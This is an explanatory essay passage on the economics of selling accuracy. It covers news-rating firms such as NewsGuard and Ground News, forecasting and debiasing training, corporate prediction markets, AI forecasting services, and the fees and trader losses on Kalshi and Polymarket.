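Still, a company can lose business customers for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its product. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission approved a merger that made Omnicom the world's largest advertising group, on the condition that Omnicom not use NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the Commission was punishing it for its opinions. NewsGuard says the Commission's chairman considers its ratings biased against conservatives. It replies that it judges left and right by the same criteria and scores Fox News above MSNBC.

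Individuals may get less from such ratings than advertisers do. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, ran a field experiment that added such labels to people's search results and social media feeds. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968 of them. After three weeks they detected no average change in how much low-quality news people read, and the labels did not make people better at recognising popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The people who had been reading the most misinformation did show signs of improvement. An advertiser can set its software to follow the ratings on every site, whereas a reader has to notice a label, trust it and skip an article that looked interesting.

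NewsGuard (2026) is trying again to sell to individuals. In June 2026 it launched an AI chatbot that answers questions about the news using only 12,000 sources that its staff rate as reliable. The chatbot costs $6 a month, and NewsGuard says half of the revenue will go to the publishers it cites. The company says its audits found that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time on controversial news topics. People can ask other chatbots about the news for free, so subscribers will be paying largely for the reliability NewsGuard promises.

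Brill expects the customers to be people who already pay for online news. But Brill's biggest worry, in an interview with McPhee (2026) in *What I've learned*, was "does anybody care anymore about what's reliable?" Brill said the chatbot had been well received in its first month but gave no subscriber numbers.

Only 2.9% of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5% the year before, even though AI companies need reliable text and can afford to pay for it. About 63% of the organisations do not block AI companies' software from copying their websites. An AI company has little reason to pay for fact-checks it can collect for free, although free access does not oblige it to use them well.

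Other commercial suppliers depend on the same few funders as the charities. Logically Facts, the fact-checking arm of the technology company Logically, stopped publishing in 2025 after losing its revenue from Meta and TikTok. Full Fact, a British charity, offers software that finds claims worth checking to other fact-checkers, who are also funded largely by grants and platforms.

### Ground News and its rivals

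Ground News is unusual because it sells mainly to individuals. The Canadian company is run by its co-founder Harleen Kaur, a former space engineer. Its app collects articles from more than 40,000 outlets, groups those about the same event, and adds a short AI-written summary. A coloured bar shows how much of the coverage comes from outlets on the left, on the right and in the centre. When Florida moved to end school vaccine mandates in September 2025, the app listed 69 articles, 55% from the centre, 37% from the left and 5% from the right, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Business of Balance* (2025). The app's Blindspot feature picks out stories that one side has largely ignored.

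Ground News relies on other organisations to judge outlets. Its political ratings are averages of those from AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check. The last two also supply its "factuality" ratings, which describe how reliable an outlet's reporting is. Only paying users can see the factuality ratings.

Ground News' *Give the gift of perspective* lists a one-year gift of the Vantage plan, which includes the app's best features, at $99.99. Discounts are common. The StarTalk podcast episode *Fixing the Internet with Harleen Kaur* came with a link for 40% off, which would bring the price down to about $60. Some users don't pay for the app themselves. For example, the public library in Lake Geneva, Wisconsin, has a plan for its patrons.

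The team worked on the free version for 14 months before they felt able to market to paying customers, Kaur recalled in *New product feature launch*, an interview with Velocity, the start-up incubator that supported the company.

Ground News's current number of paying customers isn't public, and the company declined to give the Columbia Journalism Review a figure. Its website had just under eight million visits in July 2025, and its app has had millions of downloads, but most users may be on the free version.

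Ground News sponsored 1,863 YouTube videos in the first half of 2025, more than any other brand and three times as many as a year earlier, according to Axios' *YouTube sponsorships surge 54% as brands bet on creators* (2025). The videos had 664 million views. If Ground News paid $20 per thousand views (an assumption, since it does not publish its costs), the campaign cost about $13 million. It would recover that from about 220,000 new subscribers paying $60 each, or one for every 3,000 views. Ground News probably tripled its sponsorships because it found that they bring in customers, but it may be spending investors' money in the hope that they will.

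Even 220,000 subscribers would be far fewer than large newspapers have. The Wall Street Journal has 4.3 million digital subscribers and the New York Times has 12.2 million, although about a third of the Times's subscribers pay only for other products, such as games and recipes. But only 62 English-language publishers are known to have more than 100,000, so a news app that reached that level would be doing well.

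AllSides has offered a similar service since 2012 but has found it harder to support itself through subscriptions. Subscriptions and donations once supplied over half of its revenue, but only 23% in 2022, according to AllSides' *Ownership Information*. In 2022, 72% came from services to clients, such as educational programmes and technology, and about 4% from advertising. The company told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 that it was not yet profitable.

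Some AllSides supporters pay by investing. A crowdfunding campaign in 2024 raised $254,487 from 467 people, about half of its listed maximum of $500,000 (P2PMarketData). AllSides was raising money from the public again in April 2026, when it had more than 700 owners (Gable, 2026, *If you missed the deadline, don't worry, you can still invest*). The 2024 investors put an average of $545 each into an unprofitable company. They may be hoping for a return, but many probably just like what it does.

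Part of AllSides' difficulty may be that ratings are easy to copy. AllSides' chief operating officer says Ground News uses its ratings without formal permission and pays nothing for them. The founder of Media Bias/Fact Check says he has no agreement with Ground News either, while Ad Fontes says Ground News does pay. Ground News would not comment. If these accounts are right, Ground News, which has a popular app and a large marketing budget, is charging for ratings made by others, some of whom earn nothing from it.

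Smaller products have had mixed results. Otherweb, an app that filters out low-quality news, had raised only $3.3 million by October 2024, according to Axios (2024). The Factual, which used software to score the credibility of articles, sold itself to Yahoo in 2022. Tangle, a newsletter that sets out what the left and the right are saying about one topic a day, has done better. It earns over $4 million a year, mostly from subscriptions, and 16% of its free readers start paying, according to Brooker (2026), in *Politics newsletter makes nearly $4m in subs despite giving most content away*. Tangle gives most of its content away, so its subscribers presumably also want to support it.

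### Accuracy, breadth or self-image

People probably don't subscribe to Ground News to make better decisions. If the benefit is $2 for each $20 decision, as in the earlier example, a subscriber would need to base 50 such decisions a year on the news to justify paying $100. Investors and some professionals might do so, but most people do not.

Subscribers could still want accuracy for its own sake, and comparing outlets can provide it. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, an outlet's report r blends the facts x with its readers' beliefs b, giving the beliefs a weight of w. Someone who knows b and w can therefore work backwards to the facts:

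x = (r − wb) / (1 − w).

In the earlier example, where w was 0.5 and readers expected 4% growth, readers can infer from a report of 3% that the facts point to 2%. A rating of the outlet's politics is a rough guide to b, so it can help readers correct for slant.

Taking the middle of the coverage is easier but less reliable. If a second outlet's readers expect 2% growth, and it therefore correctly reports 2%, the average of the two reports is 2.5%, which is wrong because the two audiences are wrong on average. The Columbia Journalism Review similarly criticises Ground News, arguing that how far a story departs from other coverage doesn't measure how true it is. Ground News charges for its factuality ratings, so most users see only the political breakdown.

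Kaur responds that the app shows false claims next to the articles that correct them. For example, an outlet's claim that the drug ivermectin cured Covid would appear beside reports that it did not. The company does not mark any version as right or wrong. It leaves readers to decide, which takes effort that Kaur admits many people would rather avoid.

When asked whether people really want to understand the news better, Kaur told StarTalk that "nobody wants to be gamed". Not wanting to be gamed is different from wanting to be right. Someone may resent media manipulation without minding their own errors, and may be especially glad to spot manipulation by the other side. Ground News has sponsored both Adam Conover, a left-wing commentator, and PaxTube, a far-right one. Conover promised viewers "the real truth", while PaxTube said the app was fixing a broken news landscape. Each audience could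 take the pitch as a promise to expose its opponents.

The gift page appeals to self-image more openly, recommending the Vantage plan for someone who "never settles for half the story" and enjoys having their worldview challenged. A person can enjoy that description without opening an article from the other side. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who founded FactCheck.org, told the Columbia Journalism Review that people who ask for unbiased news really want news that shares their own biases. That seems too strong when applied to users of an app whose main feature is a list of outlets they disagree with. But it is a good reason for caution about surveys in which more than half of Americans say they prefer news with no particular point of view.

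Newspaper subscribers also seem to pay for more than accuracy. In October 2024 Jeff Bezos, who owns the Washington Post, stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. About 300,000 people, more than 12% of its digital subscribers, cancelled within two weeks, according to the reports that Tobitt cites. The decision did not change the paper's news reporting. Some subscribers may have feared that Bezos would interfere there next, but many seem to have been paying for a newspaper that stood for something they believed in.

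Ground News could run an experiment to separate people's motives for subscribing, offering some visitors a plan with only the factuality ratings and others a plan with only the political comparisons, at the same price. It could also check whether subscribers read the stories that their own side ignores or mostly those that the other side ignores.

At least one experiment has tested how Ground News affects its readers. Bram (2024), in *Beyond partisan filters*, varied the stories in Blindspot Report, a weekly Ground News email that then had about 115,000 subscribers. The study surveyed 1,234 of them about four political issues before and after they received the email in July 2021. They were mostly men, were well educated, and had signed up because they wanted balanced news, so they should have been easier to persuade than most people. Even so, three of the four stories did not change their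 views.

The exception was a story about the Biden administration's decision to turn back refugees fleeing Cuba by sea. Democrats who received it came to see the two parties as closer together on the issue, and Republicans became more favourable to admitting the refugees. The Republican result is weaker than it looks, because left-leaning outlets had ignored the story, so it was not a blind spot for Republicans. They may have been reacting against Biden's decision. The change in Republicans' views could also have been due to chance among the 642 participants who had definitely opened the email.

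Bram measured people's opinions, not their accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether Ground News makes its readers more accurate. The Democrats' response is the closest it comes to evidence that Ground News can. They had probably expected Biden to be more welcoming to refugees, and they changed their view of the parties when they learned otherwise. The story gave them specific, surprising information about their own side, which they would not have got from a bar chart of left and right coverage.

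## Calibration courses, debiasing training and forecasting services

Calibration courses and debiasing training are meant to improve how people judge what they read, whereas fact-checks and news apps are meant to improve the reading material itself. Forecasting services sell the judgements of forecasters with a good record. Researchers have tested some of this training in randomised experiments, so it is possible to compare how well it works with how many people want it.

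### Putting a score on a belief

People are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In calibration training, people usually answer many questions, state how confident they are in each answer, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who finds that only 60% of their "90% sure" answers were correct can learn to be less sure.

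The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.

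Forecasters do best under this rule by stating what they really believe. If an event has a chance p of happening and the forecaster says r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The last term is the penalty for stating the wrong level of confidence, and it disappears only when r equals p.

That penalty can be large even for professionals. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners how likely various statements about world affairs were to be true. When they said 90%, the statements were true only 57% of the time. Their average score on those statements was about 0.245 + 0.109 = 0.354, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%. Across all the questions, 68% of officials scored worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were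 true more often, so they did know something about the subject, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

The Brier score can also be roughly converted into money. Suppose someone is offered contracts that pay S dollars if a statement is true, at prices spread evenly between zero and S. They think the statement has probability r of being true, so they buy whenever the price is below rS. If the statement is false, they lose an average of Sr²/2 per offer. If it is true, they miss an average of S(1 − r)²/2 in profit per offer by turning down the more expensive contracts. Either way, the cost of not knowing the answer is S/2 times the Brier score. Improving the score by 0.02 is worth 1% of the stake, which is 20 cents on a $20 decision and $10,000 on a $1 million one.

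### What an hour of training does

The best evidence on forecasting courses comes from a tournament that began in 2011. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid five university-based teams to compete at forecasting political and economic events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and gave them 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. It randomly assigned some of the volunteers to a course of no more than an hour. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, revise their forecasts in proportion to new evidence, and watch for common biases.

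Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. Their lead lasted through forecasting seasons of eight to ten months. They did not seem to be working harder, since both groups reported spending about four hours a week on the task in the last year. Comparing a question with similar past events seems to have been the most useful principle. Forecasters who said they used it were more accurate, but those who used the course's political science material were not.

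But these volunteers were unusual. About two-thirds had some graduate education, and the analysis included only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. They received gift certificates worth up to $250 for taking part, so the experiment shows that the course works on willing people but provides little evidence of whether they would have bought it.

If a typical forecaster scores 0.20, a 10% improvement is 0.02. That improvement would earn someone who makes ten $20 decisions a month about $24 a year, which is a fair return on an hour's work but would cover only a small course fee. A company could recover a $10,000 fee on a single $1 million decision.

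Even shorter training can help. Friedman showed a random subset of officials a two-minute graph of how overconfident earlier participants had been. They then scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. But 0.274 is still worse than the score for answering 50% every time, and the officials answered the questions straight after seeing the graph, so the benefit may have been brief. A general warning about overconfidence would also harm the accuracy of people who are already too cautious. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the analysts underconfident. Standard calibration training avoids this problem by showing people their own results.

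Debiasing training aims to reduce particular errors of judgement. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), also funded by IARPA, tested two detective games and two instructional videos. Participants took a test of bias in their judgements, then played a game for about an hour or watched a 30-minute video. They took similar tests straight afterwards and two or three months later. Unlike the videos, the games let players practise and gave them feedback on their own mistakes.

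| Biases | Training | Reduction straight afterwards | Reduction at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking confirming evidence; thinking oneself less biased than others; blaming character for what circumstances caused | Game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| | Video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Clinging to the first number seen; judging probability by resemblance; assuming that others think alike | Game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
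| | Video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

About 240 people completed the training in each experiment, and about four-fifths of them returned for the follow-up. Everyone received some training, so part of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the tests, but that can't explain why the games did better than the videos. Several of the researchers had helped to make the games, although independent analysts checked the results.

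Immediately after training, people who had watched a video were better at recognising and naming the biases than people who had played a game, but worse at avoiding them. Customers who judge a course by how much they seem to have learned might therefore choose the less effective one. This is another instance of the credence-good problem, and it gives sellers a reason to focus on teaching the names of biases.

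### Does it carry over to real decisions?

A company that buys training cares about decisions its staff make weeks later, when nobody has reminded them about bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, came close to testing this with 290 students at the French business school HEC Paris. The students played one of the detective games at different times. In a separate course, they worked on a case about a racing team deciding whether to race despite the risk of engine failure. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the data, read properly, showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

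Among students who had already played the game, 58.8% wrongly chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who had not. Sellier and colleagues describe trained students as 29% less likely to race, but the reduction in the raw shares is about 19%. Students picked their own training slots, so better decision-makers may have signed up for earlier ones. That explanation is less likely because the difference was at least as large among students who played within three days before or after the case. Still, most trained students chose to race, and the case was a class exercise.

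In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave 40 minutes of training to more than half of the national risk analysts in a European country and to a group of master's students. Both groups relied less on confirming evidence afterwards. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and it again measured the outcome with a test rather than with the analysts' real assessments.

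Reviews of the wider literature are less encouraging. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of biased results. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 adequate studies of whether the benefits last and only one of whether they carry over to other settings.

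Longer courses may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports on 397 philosophy students, some of whom took a semester-long class that drilled five rules of reasoning. The class taught the rules as rhymes ("If something impresses, it probably regresses") and kept returning to them in new contexts. Those who took it improved by more than 0.8 standard deviations on four of the rules, and the benefit remained 16 months later. But students had chosen their own classes, and few employers would release staff for a semester.

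An hour of training produces a modest improvement that can last for months, at least on tasks that resemble the training. Nobody has yet shown that buying a course improves an organisation's decisions.

### Who buys training and forecasts

The Good Judgment Project's success led to a company, Good Judgment, which sells the project's methods. Its longer workshops run for four or eight hours, according to a brochure (Good Judgment, 2021). Good Judgment's *Public Workshops* advertised two online sessions of two and a half hours each in May 2025, with a special rate for governments, charities and students. The company also tailors private workshops to an organisation's needs.

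Individuals attend the public workshops, but perhaps not many. A journalist for Entrepreneur joined one that had about 12 people, including someone from the US Department of Defense. Those who showed enough talent could move closer to becoming a "superforecaster", the company's name for forecasters with outstanding records, so some participants may have been paying for a chance at a credential or a new line of work.

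The company's other main product is its forecasts. Good Judgment sells subscriptions to FutureFirst, which updates its superforecasters' probabilities every day and lets clients request questions. Its advertising features a testimonial from the investment firm Man Group. Investors are close to ideal customers for accuracy, because a better probability can lead directly to a better trade and the results arrive quickly enough to check. The mid-2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the cost of commissioning a team of superforecasters to research a question for weeks at tens of thousands of dollars.

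Good Judgment is a private company and does not publish its revenue. Hubbard Decision Research, a consultancy that teaches calibration as part of its work on measuring business risks, does not publish its revenue either. Both sell mostly to organisations, for which a course costs little compared with what is at stake in the decisions it might improve.

Individuals can get much the same training for free. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid developers to build a calibration game for its own staff and let the public play it on the website of Clearer Thinking, which offers free tools for better reasoning. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events and see their scores, is also free and has relied heavily on grants. Free alternatives make it hard to charge individuals, but they also show that price isn't what keeps most people away.

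Governments have paid for much of the research but made little use of it. IARPA funded both the forecasting tournament and the debiasing games, yet according to Friedman, most national security organisations still do not systematically collect data on their staff's biases. The time required is not a convincing excuse, because running Friedman's survey, processing the answers and giving every participant individual feedback took about twenty minutes per group.

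Heerma van Voss and colleagues suggest that analysts may doubt that debiasing works, or may think they don't need it. The analysts in their experiment considered themselves less biased than the average person both before and after the training. People who overrated their ability to spot false news undervalued fact-checks for a similar reason.

People rarely refuse training when someone else arranges and pays for it. In most of the groups that Friedman surveyed, more than 90% of officials took part, because their military colleges had made the exercise part of the curriculum. At HEC Paris, all but two of 318 students accepted an offer of free training in "managerial decision making", although at least 22 of them did not turn up. Few people seem to object to becoming more accurate, but they don't seek it out, so an employer has to care enough to schedule the training. Employers may hesitate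 because calibration is useful in any job, so staff can take the benefit with them when they leave.

### Prediction markets inside companies

Some companies have tried to improve their forecasts by letting employees bet on the outcomes. In an internal prediction market, employees trade contracts on questions such as whether a product will launch on time. Those who know a project is in trouble can profit by betting against it, without having to tell their manager.

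Google ran an early and unusually large internal prediction market. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz studied its first two and a half years in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2008) and found that prices were too optimistic about the company. New employees were especially optimistic, and the bias grew on days when Google's shares were rising. People who sat within a few feet of each other tended to trade alike, which suggests that information was spreading by conversation.

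In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third company, which they had named as Koch Industries in a 2013 working paper. The markets had few traders and weak incentives, and some traders had a stake in the outcome. Even so, the markets' forecasts were more accurate than the experts' at all three companies, reducing the mean squared error (the same kind of measure as the Brier score) by as much as 25%.

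The blog post *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) described these results as a success. Robin Hanson, an economist who has promoted such markets since the 1980s, replied that whether the markets had worked depended on what "worked" meant, because the companies had discontinued them. If organisations want accurate forecasts, it is puzzling that these companies dropped a product that outperformed its rivals.

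Hanson's explanation is that managers want excuses more than forecasts. A manager whose project is late can usually say that nobody could have foreseen the problems. That excuse is hard to maintain if everyone in the company could see a market price that implied a 20% chance of finishing on time for three months. The market also limits managers' discretion, because anyone who ignores the price and is wrong looks worse than if there had been no price.

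On this view, the employer is less comfortable with being corrected than it seems. The company gains from knowing that a project is weak, but the person who decides whether to keep the market may be the one whose project looks bad. In *Superforecasting*, Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) recommend better forecasting but likewise warn executives that it requires a firm to expose how unreliable its predictions are, along with the people who make them.

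This is probably not the whole explanation. Embarrassed managers should have closed the markets on their own deadlines and kept the harmless ones, such as those on customer demand. Google's markets also tended to be too optimistic, so they would often have made projects look better than they were. And Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) note in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a report for the lending company Upstart, that Google later started a new internal market. It would have been unlikely to do so if its managers had found the first one intolerable, though different managers may have been in charge by then.

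A simpler possibility is that few decisions depended on the prices. Cutting the mean squared error by 25% makes the typical error only about 13% smaller. If a carmaker's sales forecast is usually wrong by 10,000 cars, the market would reduce that to about 8,700, which may not be enough to change a production plan. A forecast of a launch date is even less useful if the company has already committed to the launch. This could explain why the markets disappeared even if nobody felt threatened by them. It is less convincing for sales forecasts, because manufacturers routinely use them to plan, and even a small improvement should have some value.

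Running costs matter mainly for smaller firms. The prizes were small, but someone had to write precise questions and settle disputes, and employees spent working time trading. If 200 employees each spend an hour a month on the market, at $75 an hour, their time costs $180,000 a year. If the market improves the average Brier score by 0.02, it pays for itself only when decisions worth at least $18 million a year depend on its prices. Ford and Google make far larger decisions than that, but a company with 300 employees might not.

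These explanations also reinforce one another. If nobody has to act on the prices, the market is worth little to the company, so even mild irritation among managers is enough to end it. Hanson's theory would be much stronger if companies had also dropped markets that clearly guided large decisions. On the available evidence, his explanation is plausible for markets on deadlines and other questions that reflect on particular managers, but lack of use better explains why companies dropped the other markets.

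### AI forecasters

AI has made forecasts far cheaper. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 the typical member of the public had fallen from second to 22nd place on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, mostly because AI models had overtaken them. The most accurate systems use software to guide a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, through a long research process. By mid-2026, these systems were nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters. Humans took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best systems would match top professionals in about six months.

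The same essay describes a product that anyone can buy. FutureSearch charged $8 to estimate the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. The service took five minutes, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. Preseen's system, which was not yet open to the public, estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. The buyer won't know the outcome until 2040, and even then one event will be little evidence of whether 7% was a good estimate.

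An $8 forecast costs about a thousandth as much as hiring a team of superforecasters, but that is still expensive for someone who is merely curious. A forecast that improves the user's Brier score by 0.05 pays for itself only when at least $320 is at stake. Many people face such decisions a few times a year, when they change jobs or buy a car, but few would think of commissioning a forecast, and general chatbots will give one at no extra charge. According to the essay, ordinary chatbots are about 9 to 12 months behind the specialised systems, so a specialist has to persuade customers to pay for a lead that will soon disappear.

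The clearest earnings have come from trading on forecasts rather than selling them. One founder told the essay's author that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a public prediction market. FutureSearch would have to sell 250,000 forecasts at $8 each to take in as much. A trader profits directly from accurate forecasts and doesn't need customers who can recognise accuracy. But the founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the system had already taken most of the easy profits and others were competing for the rest. As trading profits shrink, AI forecasting companies will have more reason to look for paying customers. The number they have so far isn't public, and FutureSearch was offering $20 of free credit to attract users.

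AI forecasters may be easier to sell than human ones, since they are quick, cheap and always available under the same brand name. Buyers may still reject answers they dislike. The essay's author asked FutureSearch and Preseen about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause in which the author's own movement had invested heavily. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. The author had argued in the same essay that people should trust such systems, but decided that this question was probably outside their expertise.

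## The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket

The AI system that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi won that money from other traders. Kalshi works much like the markets that Google and Ford ran for their employees, but it is open to the public, and traders risk their own money. It has had a US federal licence since 2020. Its main rival, Polymarket, began as a market for cryptocurrency holders and now also runs a regulated US exchange. People spend far more on these exchanges than on news apps or forecasting courses, but they may not be buying accuracy.

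### A 60-cent contract

Suppose a Yes contract on whether a bill will pass this year costs 60 cents. It pays $1 if the bill passes and nothing otherwise, so the price implies a 60% chance. For each person who buys Yes at 60 cents, someone else must buy No at 40 cents, and their payments make up the $1 that goes to the winner.

One of the two, the maker, posts an offer and waits. The other, the taker, accepts it. Kalshi's standard fee for takers is

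0.07 × P(1 − P)

per contract, where P is the price in dollars. Makers pay about a quarter as much, according to River Markets, and some products have their own rates, according to Allium's *Kalshi Fees*. At 60 cents, the taker's fee is 1.68 cents and the maker's is 0.42 cents. The table shows what happens if a taker buys 100 Yes contracts and a maker holds the other side.

| | The bill passes | The bill fails |
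|---|---|---|
| Taker, who bought Yes | +$38.32 | −$61.68 |
| Maker, who bought No | −$40.42 | +$59.58 |
| Kalshi | +$2.10 | +$2.10 |

The two traders together pay in $102.10 and get back $100, whatever Congress does. One of them can profit, but traders as a group always lose the fees. The taker can expect a profit only if the true chance of passage is above 61.68%.

Takers also face a gap between the best offers on each side. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes an inflation contract for which Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72 cents. Anyone who bought both would have paid $1.04 for a guaranteed $1.

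Someone who only wants to know whether a bill will pass can read the price on Kalshi's website for free. A company that has to prepare for the new law therefore gets the forecast's full practical value, while the traders bear the cost of producing it. So the exchange has to earn its money from people who want something besides a forecast.

### Savers, gamblers and professionals

In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024), Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish went through the kinds of people who might trade and argued that hardly anyone has a reason to trade on most questions. They blamed this lack of demand for the small size of prediction markets, which enthusiasts had usually blamed on gambling laws.

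Savers want their money to grow, and shares tend to rise in the long run because companies use investors' money to produce things. A prediction market only moves money from losers to winners and takes a fee. If it paid interest on the money tied up in contracts, it would only be as good for savers as a savings account.

Gamblers accept an expected loss in return for excitement, but they like quick results and events that other people are following. In March 2024, bettors on one site had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a match then in progress between two obscure players at a minor tournament in Naples. A question about what Congress will do by December is slow to resolve, and most people find it dull.

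Professional traders, or "sharps", want to profit from knowing more than others, so they need people to win money from. Whitaker and Mazlish imagine a small market where the price is 50 cents, the right price is 60 cents, and $100 of buying is enough to correct it. A trader who does this pays an average of about 55 cents each for some 180 contracts and can expect to gain 5 cents on each. The expected profit is $9, or about $6 after Kalshi's fee, which is little money for the research involved.

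A market with only expert traders may not function. When one expert offers to buy at 60 cents, the others should suspect that the offer reflects information they lack, and decline to sell. Economists have proved that in the extreme case, where all traders are rational and know this of each other, nobody trades.

Whitaker and Mazlish concluded that markets on a wide range of important questions would need subsidies, and that even full legalisation would not dramatically expand them. At the time, only ten contracts on Kalshi had volume above $100,000.

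### The boom

Traders exchanged $19.46 billion of contracts in one week of September 2026, about 80% of it on Kalshi (ReadWrite, *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B*, 2026). That total includes "combos", which bundle several bets into one and can inflate the figures. Without combos, Kalshi handled $33.3 billion in the 30 days to mid-November and Polymarket's US exchange $6.3 billion (Grigera Naón, *How Novig became the third biggest prediction market site*, 2026). Volume greatly overstates how much money people have at risk, because a contract that changes hands ten times is counted ten times.

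Kalshi doesn't have to publish its accounts, but Sacra's *Polymarket's 0.3% Blended Take* estimates that it keeps about 1.2% of its trading volume. At that rate, Kalshi would have earned $400 million in those 30 days, or nearly $5 billion over a year, although the period included both an election and the football season. Sacra estimates that Polymarket keeps only 0.3% of its volume and earns about $375 million a year. Polymarket charged traders nothing until January 2026, and it collected $24 million in fees in the first three months, according to the data company Dune.

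Investors expect much more. Kalshi's funding round in May 2026 valued it at $22 billion. By early November another had valued it at $40 billion, according to Dawson (2026), in *Kalshi raises $1 billion to continue financial exchange expansion*. That is near the top of the range of $22.8 billion to $42.1 billion that the research firm PitchBook had estimated in September, as Roberts (2026) describes in *How much is Kalshi really worth?*

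Sport accounts for more than 80% of trading across the industry, according to Grigera Naón, though Polymarket has historically had a wider mix. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and grouped the money traded by subject.

| Subject | Amount paid | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | $8.72 billion | 36.8% |
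| Politics | $6.74 billion | 28.5% |
| Crypto | $5.97 billion | 25.2% |
| Culture | $1.01 billion | 4.3% |
| Finance | $0.81 billion | 3.4% |
| Technology | $0.26 billion | 1.1% |
| Weather | $0.16 billion | 0.7% |

Crypto accounted for two-thirds of the individual purchases, so most of the crypto bets must have been small. Polymarket's fee schedule has a separate line for contracts on whether the price of bitcoin will rise or fall in the next 5 or 15 minutes. Such a forecast seems unlikely to improve any decisions except other bets.

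Elections draw attention to the exchanges but bring them business only occasionally. Trading on politics reached $729 million on Kalshi on the day of the November 2026 midterms, but on most other days of the year elections made up less than 0.5% of its volume. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, counted $2.7 billion of trading on the 2026 elections across both exchanges. The 2024 elections had drawn $8.5 billion.

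The commentator Richard Hanania once expected prediction markets to transform the search for truth. He credits Whitaker and Mazlish with changing his mind, even though the boom disproved their main prediction. Hanania thinks they were wrong about gamblers, because exchanges can keep listing new questions that settle quickly, and plenty of people will bet on things other than sport. But they were right that the markets need people who are willing to lose money, and Hanania sees little betting on fundamental questions, such as which economic policies produce growth.

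The volume figures mostly support this reading, but Whitaker and Mazlish underestimated how much the law mattered and how patient gamblers would be. Kalshi only began to offer sports contracts in January 2025, and trading grew rapidly once the federal government stopped opposing them. People had already traded $3.1 billion of contracts on the 2028 presidential election two years before the vote, although they can sell those contracts at any time without waiting for the result.

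On the other hand, their account of gamblers would predict a boom consisting mainly of sports betting once it was allowed. The exchanges also have legal advantages over ordinary bookmakers. They have accepted customers from age 18, while bookmakers usually require customers to be 21, and they avoid state gambling taxes by arguing that only the federal government can regulate them.

People also trade on subjects other than sport. Kalshi's $33.3 billion was about 64% of the industry's volume, which implies a total of $52 billion in 30 days. If a fifth of that was on other subjects, it came to about $10 billion, more than people traded on the 2024 elections during the whole campaign.

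### Who wins and who loses

Bürgi and colleagues examined over 300,000 prices of Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, and calculated what buyers would have earned by holding each contract until the result. On average, buyers would have lost over 60% of their money on contracts that cost 10 cents or less, and made a small profit on those above 50 cents. Economists call gamblers' tendency to overpay for unlikely outcomes the favourite–longshot bias, and have observed it for as long as they have studied betting.

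Takers lost an average of 31.46% per contract, and makers lost 9.64%. Both averages can be negative, even though one trader's loss is another's gain, because they give every contract equal weight, however little it cost. Suppose that a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time. Its buyer loses 40% on average, while the person on the other side pays 95 cents for a 97% chance of $1 and gains about 2%. The average of the two returns is −19%, even though the first trader's loss of 2 cents equals the second's gain. The average return per dollar is therefore much higher than the average return per contract.

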